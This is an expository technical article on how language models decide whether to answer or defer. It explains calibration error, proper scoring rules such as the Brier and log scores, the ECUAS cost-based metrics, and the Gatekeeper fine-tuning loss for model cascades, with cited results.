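# Proper scoring rules, calibration error and deferral in language models

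## Deferral, calibration and proper scoring rules

A language model defers when it passes a question to a person or another model instead of answering it. At a help desk, a small, cheap model may answer the easy questions and send the rest to a larger one. A medical model may send doubtful cases to a doctor. Abstention, in which the model declines to answer (for example, by writing "I don't know"), is mathematically the same as deferral if every refusal carries the same penalty. In both cases, the decision to answer usually depends on the model's confidence, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that its answer is right.

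Researchers judge confidence estimates mainly with proper scoring rules and expected calibration error. Proper scoring rules come from weather forecasting and date from 1950, while expected calibration error is more common in machine learning. Neither directly measures the quality of deferral, though both are closely related to it.

### The decision to answer or defer

Suppose a model has produced an answer, and let η (eta) be the true probability that the answer is right. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0, and passing the question on costs c. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − η, while deferring costs c for certain. Answering is cheaper when 1 − η < c, which is the same as

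η > 1 − c.

The model should answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold t = 1 − c, where c is the penalty for deferring as a fraction of the penalty for an error. If deferring is penalized a fifth as much as an error (c = 0.2), the threshold is 80%. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who wrote on the problem in 1957 and 1970. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces modern work on abstention to the 1970 paper.

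The rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out that with c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. Their method therefore learns which side of the threshold each case falls on without estimating the probability itself.

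The single number c can also account for an expert who makes mistakes. If a larger model is wrong on 15% of questions and each call to it is counted as equivalent to 0.05 errors, then c = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. A single value of c works only if the expert is equally reliable on every question. Otherwise, both c and the threshold change between questions.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

Nobody can observe η for a single answer, so a deferral system has to use the model's confidence p instead. There are several ways to obtain p.

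A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product is tiny for long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

Another way is to ask the model for a number. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the researchers show the model the question and its own response, ask for a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"), and divide the score by 100.

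In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples made it much more reliable.

The many variants include a large family of methods that sample several answers and measure how much the answers agree. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, 16 of which need access to the model's internals and so do not work on closed commercial models.

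These readings can differ greatly for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models on four question sets fixed and changed only the text that preceded each answer when they read its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, and in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change in text reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence was better calibrated. A claim that a model is "well calibrated" therefore means little without the prompt and the method used to read its confidence.

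### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model's confidence is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. For example, seven in ten of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 should be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, and a model can be calibrated whether its accuracy is high or low.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

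ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the accuracy in the bin and confₘ is the average confidence in the bin. For example, 100 answers might fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.8. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.6, and 26 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

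Measuring calibration requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, which most benchmarks could supply, but developers seldom report it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

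ECE can also understate miscalibration, because averaging within a bin lets errors cancel. Suppose half the answers in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 72% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 98% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every confidence in it is off by ten points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that a binned calibration error is never higher than the true one. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, one model's error was about 0.02 when measured with the customary 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

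Crowding within a bin can similarly hide calibration errors. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) describes an image classifier with a gap of only 2.15% in its top bin, from 0.9 to 1. Most of the cases in that bin had confidence above 0.98, and their good calibration masked large errors between 0.9 and 0.96. These errors matter for deferral because a cost c between 0.04 and 0.1 puts the threshold in that range.

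Small test sets have the opposite effect and inflate the ECE estimate. Chance alone makes accuracy in a bin differ from confidence, and ECE counts every such difference as error. Gruber and Buettner (2022) showed in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* that the estimate falls as the test set grows, and that the bias is largest for well-calibrated models.

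### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a single stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher one. Some authors reverse the sign and speak of rewards. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), in 1950 Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest, and in 1956 John McCarthy gave the general idea its modern form.

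The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With probability η the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − p)²; otherwise it is p². The expected penalty is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = p² − 2ηp + η = (p − η)² + η(1 − η).

The expected Brier penalty is the sum of η(1 − η), which the model's report p does not affect, and (p − η)², which is zero when p = η and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right (η = 0.7), the expected penalty is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.9, and 0.30 for 1.

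Squaring matters because under the plain distance |p − y|, the expected penalty for the same answer is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. A model trained on that rule would learn to output p = 1 whenever its answer was more likely right than wrong.

The log score is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer given with confidence 0.99 receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score, and the log penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1. The choice between proper scores matters because no real model reports η exactly. Two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that this can happen even with unlimited data.

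Language models are first trained to minimise cross-entropy, which is the log score applied to the next token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used this to explain why models fresh from that training ("base" models) tend to be calibrated even about the meaning of their answers. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60%, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss. The researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. Their explanation assumes that training finds these adjustments, which is plausible and was largely supported by over 650 experiments.

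The pattern weakened when training used other objectives. In one family of models, the base version and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy were both fairly well calibrated, but a third version, trained further with direct preference optimization, was clearly not well calibrated. This method learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, and its loss is not proper. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer could also worsen calibration, even in base models.

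Penalizing errors and deferrals gives a scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose a model answers whenever its reported probability p is above 1 − c, and receives a penalty of 1 for an error and c for a deferral. Reporting the true probability, p = η, always leads to the choice with the lower expected penalty, so the rule is proper. It is not strictly proper because any other report on the same side of the threshold leads to the same choice and the same expected penalty. For example, if the true probability is 0.88, reporting 0.96 instead doesn't change the expected penalty when both values are above the threshold. Averaging the penalty over a range of values of c can remove these ties within the corresponding range of thresholds.

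### What the Brier score contains

The Brier score of a whole set of answers splits into three parts. Take all the answers with the same confidence p and let a be the share of them that are right. By the calculation above, with a in place of η, their average Brier score is (p − a)² + a(1 − a). Now average over all levels of confidence and write ā for overall accuracy. A line of algebra turns the average of a(1 − a) into ā(1 − ā) minus the average of (a − ā)², which gives

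Brier score = average of (p − a)² − average of (a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā).

The average of (p − a)² is the calibration term. The average of (a − ā)², called resolution, measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. Resolution is large when the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and it lowers the score. The remaining term, ā(1 − ā), is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which depends only on how often the model is right.

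An example adapted from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) illustrates the parts. Half the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 10% of them right, so its overall accuracy is 50%.

| Confidence reported | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
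| 0.9 on easy, 0.1 on hard | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.8 on easy, 0.2 on hard | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

ECE measures only the gap between p and a, so a constant 0.5 gets the same score as the true probabilities. The constant even gets a better score than the reports of 0.8 and 0.2, which are far more informative. *JUCAL* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both warn that a model can reach a very low ECE by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

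Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule. It is defined only for a collection of answers, whereas a scoring rule scores each answer. Even treated as a penalty on the whole collection, ECE is not strictly proper, because with unlimited data a model that reports the true probabilities gets an ECE of zero, but so does a model that always reports their average. On a finite test set, the second model's ECE is never higher than the first's and is usually lower. The first model's answers spread over several bins, each with its own chance gap between confidence and accuracy, and ECE adds up the sizes of those gaps. The second model's answers all fall in one bin, where gaps in opposite directions offset each other.

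Calibration is still useful for deferral. If p is calibrated, answers with confidence p are wrong a fraction 1 − p of the time, so comparing p with 1 − c gives the lowest expected loss of any policy that uses only p. The full form of Chow's rule uses η, the probability that the answer is correct given everything in the question, and p may leave out much of that information. In the example, the constant 0.5 averages over questions where η is 0.9 and questions where it is 0.1. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the resulting loss the grouping term, and here it is 0.16, which is all the available resolution.

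Recalibration cannot recover it. Recalibrating a model means passing its confidence through a function fitted on labelled examples. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities, and Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Such methods can work well on the calibration term. Kadavath and colleagues took a model that looked badly miscalibrated after training on human feedback and largely corrected its calibration on three tests with a single temperature of 2.5. But if the function never reverses the order of two confidences, every split it allows between answered and deferred questions was already available from some threshold on the old confidence. Recalibration can still put the split in the right place for a given c.

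### Measuring how well a model defers

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance performance is 0.5. In the example above, the constant report has an AUROC of 0.5, and the other two reports both have 0.90 because they rank the questions in the same order. Calibration and discrimination can also change separately in practice. When Kadavath and colleagues added worked examples to the P(True) prompt, calibration improved much more than AUROC.

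Two further quantities describe a model that is actually deferring. Coverage is the share of questions it answers itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those questions. If the model in the example answers only the easy half, its coverage is 50% and its selective risk 10%; if it answers everything, coverage is 100% and the risk 50%. Together they give the average cost per question:

cost = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × c.

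Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 raises coverage and traces out a risk–coverage curve. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of confidence signal can matter. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the 80% of questions with the highest average token log-probability and got 36.9% of them wrong. Using the model's true-or-false check of its own answers as the signal reduced the error at the same coverage to 27.1%, and raised the share of questions it could answer while keeping errors to 10% from under 1% to 46%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the same check beat the averaged log-probability but lost to the summed one, so the advantage does not carry over from one task to another.

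The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. A more accurate model has a lower AURC even if its confidence is no better at picking out errors. A common correction subtracts the area for an ideal ordering of the same answers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) cites several studies in which the corrected figure still depended on accuracy.

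AUROC and AURC have the opposite limitation to ECE. They depend only on how the answers are ranked, so they do not measure whether the threshold 1 − c falls in the right place. Suppose the model in the example reports 0.97 on easy questions and 0.85 on hard ones. Its AUROC is still 0.90, but with c = 0.2 it would answer every question, including the hard ones, which it gets wrong nine times in ten.

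Three questions are worth asking about any loss, reward or metric meant to improve deferral. The first is whether only the true probability optimises it, or whether any report on the correct side of 1 − c does. The second is which calibration properties hold after training on it, and whether they hold at every level of confidence or only near the threshold. The third is how well the trained model defers at the costs its users face.

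## A metric built from the cost of deferring

*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proposes a family of metrics for systems that return an answer together with an uncertainty score. The name stands for "expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems", and n is a parameter. Researchers usually grade the two outputs separately, with accuracy for the answers and AUROC or ECE for the confidence. But a user either accepts or rejects each answer, and bears the cost of that decision. ECUAS measures this cost and averages it over many values of c, the cost of a deferral, because developers seldom know c in advance.

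### The score at a single cost

Suppose the user knows c, takes p at face value and follows Chow's rule. The cost of one question is then

S_c(p, y) = 1 − y if p ≥ 1 − c (the model answers)

S_c(p, y) = c if p < 1 − c (the model defers)

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

This is the penalty described earlier, which is proper but not strictly proper. Estienne and colleagues prove that it is proper from a general fact. Suppose we take the action with the lowest expected loss under a forecaster's stated probabilities, then penalize the forecaster by the loss that results. Reporting the true probabilities leads to the action with the lowest true expected loss, so no other report can have a lower expected penalty.

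Which reports get the same score depends on c. With c = 0.2 and η = 0.7, every report below 0.8 leads to a deferral and costs 0.2, while every report of 0.8 or more leads to an answer with an expected cost of 0.3. Reports of 0.7 and 0.05 therefore get the same score. Raising c to 0.4 lowers the threshold to 0.6, so the honest report of 0.7 now leads to an answer with an expected cost of 0.3, while 0.05 still leads to a deferral, which costs 0.4.

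### Averaging over every cost

Now let c be uniform between 0 and 1. For a fixed p, the model defers when c is below 1 − p and answers when c is above it. The deferrals contribute the integral of c from 0 to 1 − p, which is (1 − p)²/2. The answers contribute 1 − y over a range of length p. Together,

average cost = (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − y)p.

For a right answer (y = 1) the second part vanishes and leaves (1 − p)²/2, half the Brier score. For a wrong answer (y = 0) the sum is

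(1 − p)²/2 + p = (1 − 2p + p² + 2p)/2 = p²/2 + 1/2.

The Brier score of a wrong answer is p², so this is half the Brier score plus one half. One formula covers both cases:

average cost = ½(p − y)² + ½(1 − y).

The average cost is half the Brier score plus half the error indicator, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. At p = 0.9, the average cost is 0.005 for a right answer and 0.905 for a wrong one.

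The error indicator matters because the Brier score measures only the confidence. A model that gets every question wrong and reports p = 0 each time has a perfect Brier score of 0. Its average cost is 0.5, the same as deferring every question when c is uniform. The expected Brier penalty for an honest report is η(1 − η), which is 0 whether the answer is certain to be wrong or certain to be right. The expected average cost is (1 − η²)/2, which always falls as the answer becomes more likely to be correct. For that reason, some training rewards for stated confidence use the same sum of the error indicator and the Brier penalty.

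### Proper scoring rules as mixtures of costs

This derivation is a special case of a much older theorem that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of threshold scores. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues credit the theorem to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Mark Schervish (1989) in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015). Schervish's paper, *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave a single method for comparing forecasters that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple decisions between two actions.

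The threshold scores in the theorem measure regret, meaning what the user pays beyond someone who knew in advance whether the answer was right. That person would accept a right answer at no cost and defer a wrong one at cost c. The regret is therefore 1 − c for accepting a wrong answer, c for deferring a right one, and 0 otherwise, which gives

S_c(p, y) = regret + c(1 − y).

The last term does not depend on p. Its average over uniform c is ½(1 − y), which is the error-indicator term in the result above. The average regret is the other term, ½(p − y)².

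Other weights on the regret give other proper scores. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight for the log score as 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. For a wrong answer, the regret is 1 − c for c between 1 − p and 1. Multiplying it by the weight leaves 1/c, whose integral over that range is −log(1 − p), the log score.

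The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein gives the theorem a practical interpretation. Someone who does not know which decisions they will face can evaluate a probability by the average loss of the decisions they might base on it, and that average is a proper scoring rule.

### The parameter n

ECUAS applies the same idea to S_c. For any weight function w(c) that is never negative, the score is

A model assigns probability p to its answer being correct, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a correct answer has none, and deferring has a penalty c between 0 and 1. Given p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the model defers when c is below 1 − p and answers otherwise. Integrating the resulting penalty over c, with a nonnegative weight w(c), gives the score S_w(p, y) = ∫ c·w(c) dc (from 0 to 1 − p) + (1 − y) ∫ w(c) dc (from 1 −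 p to 1), where lower is better.

Estienne and colleagues choose weights proportional to cⁿ⁻¹ and scale them so that an answer with the lowest possible confidence costs 1. When there are many possible answers, as in free text, the weight is wₙ(c) = (n + 1)cⁿ⁻¹ and the score of one answer is

n = 0: (1 − p) − (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

n > 0: (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − y)·((n + 1)/n)·(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

ECUASₙ is the mean of this score over a test set. At n = 1 the score simplifies to (p − y)² + (1 − y), twice the uniform average, so ECUAS₁ is the Brier score plus the error rate. (With only K possible answers, the confidence in the likeliest one cannot fall below 1/K, and the metric leaves out costs above 1 − 1/K.)

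| n | Right, p = 0.5 | Right, p = 0.9 | Wrong, p = 0.5 | Wrong, p = 0.9 | Wrong, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 2.40 | 4.62 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 1.98 |
| 128 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With n = 0, the costs between 0.01 and 0.1 carry as much total weight as those between 0.1 and 1. The metric then mostly reflects users for whom an error is far worse than a deferral, and it penalizes confident errors heavily. Estienne and colleagues recommend this setting for high-stakes uses. With a very large n, nearly all the weight is near c = 1, where deferring costs as much as an error and the model should answer almost everything, and the metric becomes the error rate.

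### Which costs a loss counts

The weights also determine where a score rewards accurate confidence. Differentiating the expected value of S_w with respect to p gives

slope = w(1 − p)·(p − η).

If every cost has positive weight, the slope is negative below η and positive above it, so the score is strictly proper. Where the weight is zero, the score is flat. A deferral loss for one known cost c puts all its weight on a single point, so it is flat except for a jump at p = 1 − c. It therefore differs from the Brier score in which costs it counts. Rewards for abstaining at a fixed threshold also count only one cost.

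Suppose a model reports 0.9 for answers that are right 70% of the time. This overconfidence adds (0.9 − 0.7)²/2 = 0.02 to the cost per question, averaged over uniform c. The increase comes entirely from values of c between 0.1 and 0.3, which put the threshold between 0.7 and 0.9. At c = 0.2, the user accepts answers when they should defer and loses 0.1 per question. At c = 0.05 or c = 0.4, the overconfidence has no effect.

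Flores and colleagues give a medical example in which the choice of costs reverses a ranking of models. Guidelines disagree on whether to offer preventive breast cancer treatment at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Of four risk models, the one trained with a 2% threshold had the worst Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it had the lowest average cost, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

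Their bounded Brier score averages only over such a range. It moves any probability outside the range to the nearest end before scoring, so it is proper but not strictly proper. A developer who knows that c lies between 0.1 and 0.3, for example, could use it for deferral and ignore calibration errors that would not harm any user.

### The dispute over the risk–coverage curve

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) also avoids fixing a single cost, but it does so by averaging over coverage. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), it estimates the expected selective risk for a target coverage chosen uniformly at random. Because AURC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, squaring every confidence would leave it unchanged. Estienne and colleagues call this insensitivity "a major flaw". AURC therefore can't show whether a user who reads 0.95 as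 a 95% chance could be badly misled.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* addresses a different weakness, the excessive influence of a few high-confidence errors. Its replacement, AUGRC, counts accepted errors as a share of all questions instead of the answered ones. With ā again for overall accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·ā(1 − ā) + ½(1 − ā)².

This formula contains only accuracy and AUROC, so AUGRC ignores calibration too.

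The objection to AURC assumes that the user sets the threshold from p itself. A developer with labelled examples can instead try every threshold and keep the one with the lowest loss, in which case a good ranking is enough. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) shows that, in ordinary two-class problems, the way the threshold is chosen can change which model has the lower expected loss. It compares a naive Bayes model, which had the better AUROC (0.79 against 0.67), with a decision tree, which had the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33). With costs distributed uniformly and thresholds taken from the stated probabilities, the tree had the lower expected loss, 0.231 against 0.328. With the best possible threshold at each cost, naive Bayes had the lower expected loss, 0.095 against 0.209.

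Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proved that the first kind of loss equals the Brier score and that the second is essentially the Brier score without its calibration term. They warn that the second loss is an optimistic limit, because the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next, even when the first dataset is large.

Results from language models support the reply. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured the share of questions in African languages that seven models could answer without exceeding their English error rates. Platt scaling for each language lowered ECE but did not change this share. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. The largest deferred best despite its higher ECE, with an AURC of 2.52%, against 3.08% for the middle model and 3.40% for the smallest. Its developers still advise setting thresholds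 on an application's own labelled data.

Estienne and colleagues accept that their metrics may be unsuitable for someone who tunes the threshold empirically and doesn't need to interpret the confidence. The two positions are closer than they look, since Flores and colleagues point out that choosing the best threshold for a miscalibrated model amounts to recalibrating it. Tuning the threshold requires labelled data, which a company that runs one help desk can collect but a person who sees "90% sure" beside a single answer usually cannot.

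### What the metrics rank differently

Estienne and colleagues first tested ECUAS on text, image and speech classifiers, before and after recalibration. They divided each score by that of a system that only reports how common each class is, so a value of 1 matches that baseline. On a test with 100 classes, recalibrating the image classifier VGG19 cut ECE from 0.197 to 0.044 and left the error rate almost unchanged. AURC rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.092, while ECUAS₀ fell from 0.97 to 0.50. A user who takes thresholds from the stated probabilities would see a large gain that AURC does not reflect.

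They then tested seven language models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each model's confidence came from the probability of its answer's tokens, a true-or-false check of the answer, or a number the model stated. The table shows three of the models on TriviaQA. Lower is better in every column except AUROC.

| Model | Confidence from | Error rate | ECE | AUROC | AURC | ECUAS₀ | ECUAS₁ |
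|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Token probability | 0.251 | 0.164 | 0.923 | 0.070 | 0.484 | 0.382 |
| | True-or-false check | 0.251 | 0.109 | 0.889 | 0.061 | 0.496 | 0.389 |
| | Stated number | 0.246 | 0.203 | 0.756 | 0.101 | 0.823 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Token probability | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.891 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 0.182 |
| | True-or-false check | 0.119 | 0.089 | 0.881 | 0.026 | 0.573 | 0.205 |
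| | Stated number | 0.108 | 0.068 | 0.853 | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Token probability | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.855 | 0.015 | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| | True-or-false check | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.813 | 0.031 | 0.449 | 0.117 |
| | Stated number | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.743 | 0.016 | 0.503 | 0.113 |

For Qwen3.5 9B, the true-or-false check scores best on ECE and AURC, while token probability scores best on AUROC and both versions of ECUAS. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, AURC is nearly the same for all three methods, but ECUAS₀ is about twice as high for the check as for token probability. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, token probability is best at n = 0 and worst at n = 1, but the differences at n = 1 are small and the model made fewer than 30 errors.

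Across the seven models and two question sets, the best of the three methods by ECUAS₀ is also the best by AUROC in 12 of 14 cases, but by ECE and by AURC in only 8 each. AUROC would therefore usually have led to the same choice of method for a given model. AUROC is less useful for comparing models, since each model's answers define a different set of right and wrong cases. Estienne and colleagues liken this to comparing AUROC values from different datasets. ECUAS avoids the problem by including the errors in the score. When two methods are applied to the same answers, the error rates cancel and ECUAS₁ ranks the methods exactly as the Brier score does.

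The metrics disagreed most for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMLU. Token probability had the worst ECE of the three methods (0.179, against 0.037 for the stated number), the worst AURC, and a lower AUROC than the stated number. It still had the best ECUAS₀, at 0.416 against 0.461, probably because ECUAS₀ penalizes doubt about a right answer by at most 1 but has no limit on its penalty for a confident error. The log score, which has no limit in both cases, favoured the stated number, and ECUAS₁ ranked token probability last of the three.

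The theory behind ECUAS also implies that confidence in a free-text answer should be the probability of its meaning, added up over every wording that counts as the same answer. If a model splits its probability between "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", the probability of either wording alone understates the model's confidence in the answer. Other researchers had already found that grouping answers by meaning improves uncertainty scores, and Estienne and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for this.

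The TriviaQA results depend heavily on how the answers are marked. Estienne and colleagues found that automatic marking was often wrong, so they used 455 questions with checked labels. On 256 of these, every system's answer matched a reference answer exactly, and the researchers marked the other 199 by hand. For Ministral 3 8B, the measured error rate fell from 36.9% with automatic marking to 23.7% with hand marking. The true-or-false check went from the worst of the model's three methods under ECUAS₀ (0.800) to the best (0.430), and its ECE fell from 0.188 to 0.063, although the answers and confidences were the same.

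## Gatekeeper, a fine-tuning loss for handing questions to a larger model

Gatekeeper is a loss function for fine-tuning the small model in a cascade, where the small model answers first and passes some questions to a larger one. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *I Know What I Don't Know*. Fine-tuning with Gatekeeper is meant to make the small model more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong, so that the questions it would get wrong fall below a confidence threshold and go to the larger model. The larger model is unchanged.

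This loss can improve discrimination, but it sacrifices calibration in the sense used here, because the confidence that minimises it is generally not the true probability. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless call it a calibration loss.

### The two terms

The small model starts out already trained on its task. During fine-tuning, each batch of N examples is split in two according to whether the model's top prediction is currently right. The loss is

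L = α · L_corr + (1 − α) · L_incorr

L_corr = (1/N) · sum over the right examples of −log p(y)

L_incorr = (1/N) · sum over the wrong examples of KL(p ‖ U)

The first term is cross-entropy, where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. In the second term, U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. With C classes, KL(p ‖ U) equals log C minus the entropy of p. It is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and log C when it puts it all on one class. The developer chooses α between 0 and 1.

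The second term is bounded. With two classes, the divergence for a wrong answer is 0.37 at confidence 0.9 and 0.64 at confidence 0.99, and it can't exceed log 2, about 0.69. The log score for a wrong answer at confidence 0.99, by contrast, is 4.6. The penalty for doubt about a right answer has the same upper bound as the second term. This is because an example counts as right only if the correct class is the model's top prediction, and the top prediction among C classes always has a probability of at least 1/C.

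For language models, Rabanser and colleagues apply the same two terms to every token and add them up over the answer. A token counts as right if the model's most probable token at that position matches the reference, which can be a human label or the larger model's output.

Gatekeeper's loss is similar to that of Outlier Exposure, a 2018 method for detecting inputs unlike the training data. Earlier work on cascades also sorted examples into easy and hard ones, but it did so before training, while Gatekeeper repeats the sorting as the small model changes.

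After fine-tuning, the small model needs a signal that decides when to defer. For classifiers it is the highest class probability. For language models it is the average negative entropy of the token distributions,

g = (1/T) · Σₜ Σₖ pₜ(k) · log pₜ(k),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ(k) is the probability of token k at position t. The cascade keeps the small model's answer if g is at or above a threshold. The rule ignores how likely the larger model is to do better, and whether it should is a separate question about cascades.

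Averaging entropy over tokens can hide a single uncertain step. Suppose one 50-token answer has an entropy of 2 at one token and zero everywhere else, and another has an entropy of 0.05 at every token. The averages are 0.04 and 0.05, so the first answer ranks as more certain, even if its one uncertain token is the number the solution depends on.

### The confidence that minimises the loss

The following calculation does not come from the paper. Take a question with two possible classes, hold the predicted class fixed, and let η again be the probability that it is right. If the model gives that class probability q, the expected loss is

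αη · (−log q) + (1 − α)(1 − η) · [log 2 + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q · logit(q) = αη / ((1 − α)(1 − η)),

where logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). For q above one half, the left side rises with q, and the right side rises with η. The best q is therefore always higher for an answer that is more likely to be right, and a model that reached the minimum would rank its answers perfectly by η.

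The best confidence would not be calibrated. At α = 0.5, an answer with η = 0.7 gets a confidence of about 0.93. At α = 0.1, the same answer gets 0.61, and an answer with η = 0.9 gets 0.78. For any α above about 0.22, the best confidence is too high at every η. For smaller α, it is too low over a middle range of η, which runs from about 0.56 to 0.97 at α = 0.1.

These distortions matter to a user who applies Chow's rule to the stated confidence. With c = 0.2, the user would set the threshold on q at 0.8. A model trained to the minimum of the loss with α = 0.5 then answers whenever η is above 0.53, and one trained with α = 0.1 answers only when η is above 0.91. The correct threshold on q would be 0.98 for the first model and 0.66 for the second.

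In this idealised case, the equation also allows the true probability to be recovered from q:

η / (1 − η) = ((1 − α)/α) · q · logit(q).

So each η has only one optimal q, unlike with a loss for a single known c. In the terms of the previous section, Gatekeeper gives positive weight to every cost of deferring, but on a distorted scale. A real model will not reach the minimum exactly, so a developer would have to fit the correction on labelled examples. Fitting it could correct the scale but not a bad ranking, a limit on calibration that Rabanser (2025) also stresses in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*.

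With more than two classes, the loss also discards information. When the prediction is wrong, the penalty is the same whichever other class was correct. For a given q, the lowest divergence comes from dividing the remaining 1 − q equally among the other C − 1 classes, even if one of them is a strong second candidate. The condition for the best q becomes

q · [logit(q) + log(C − 1)] = αη / ((1 − α)(1 − η)).

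The table gives the solutions for several numbers of classes. The number of classes in the last row is about the vocabulary size of Google's Gemma models, where each token is a class.

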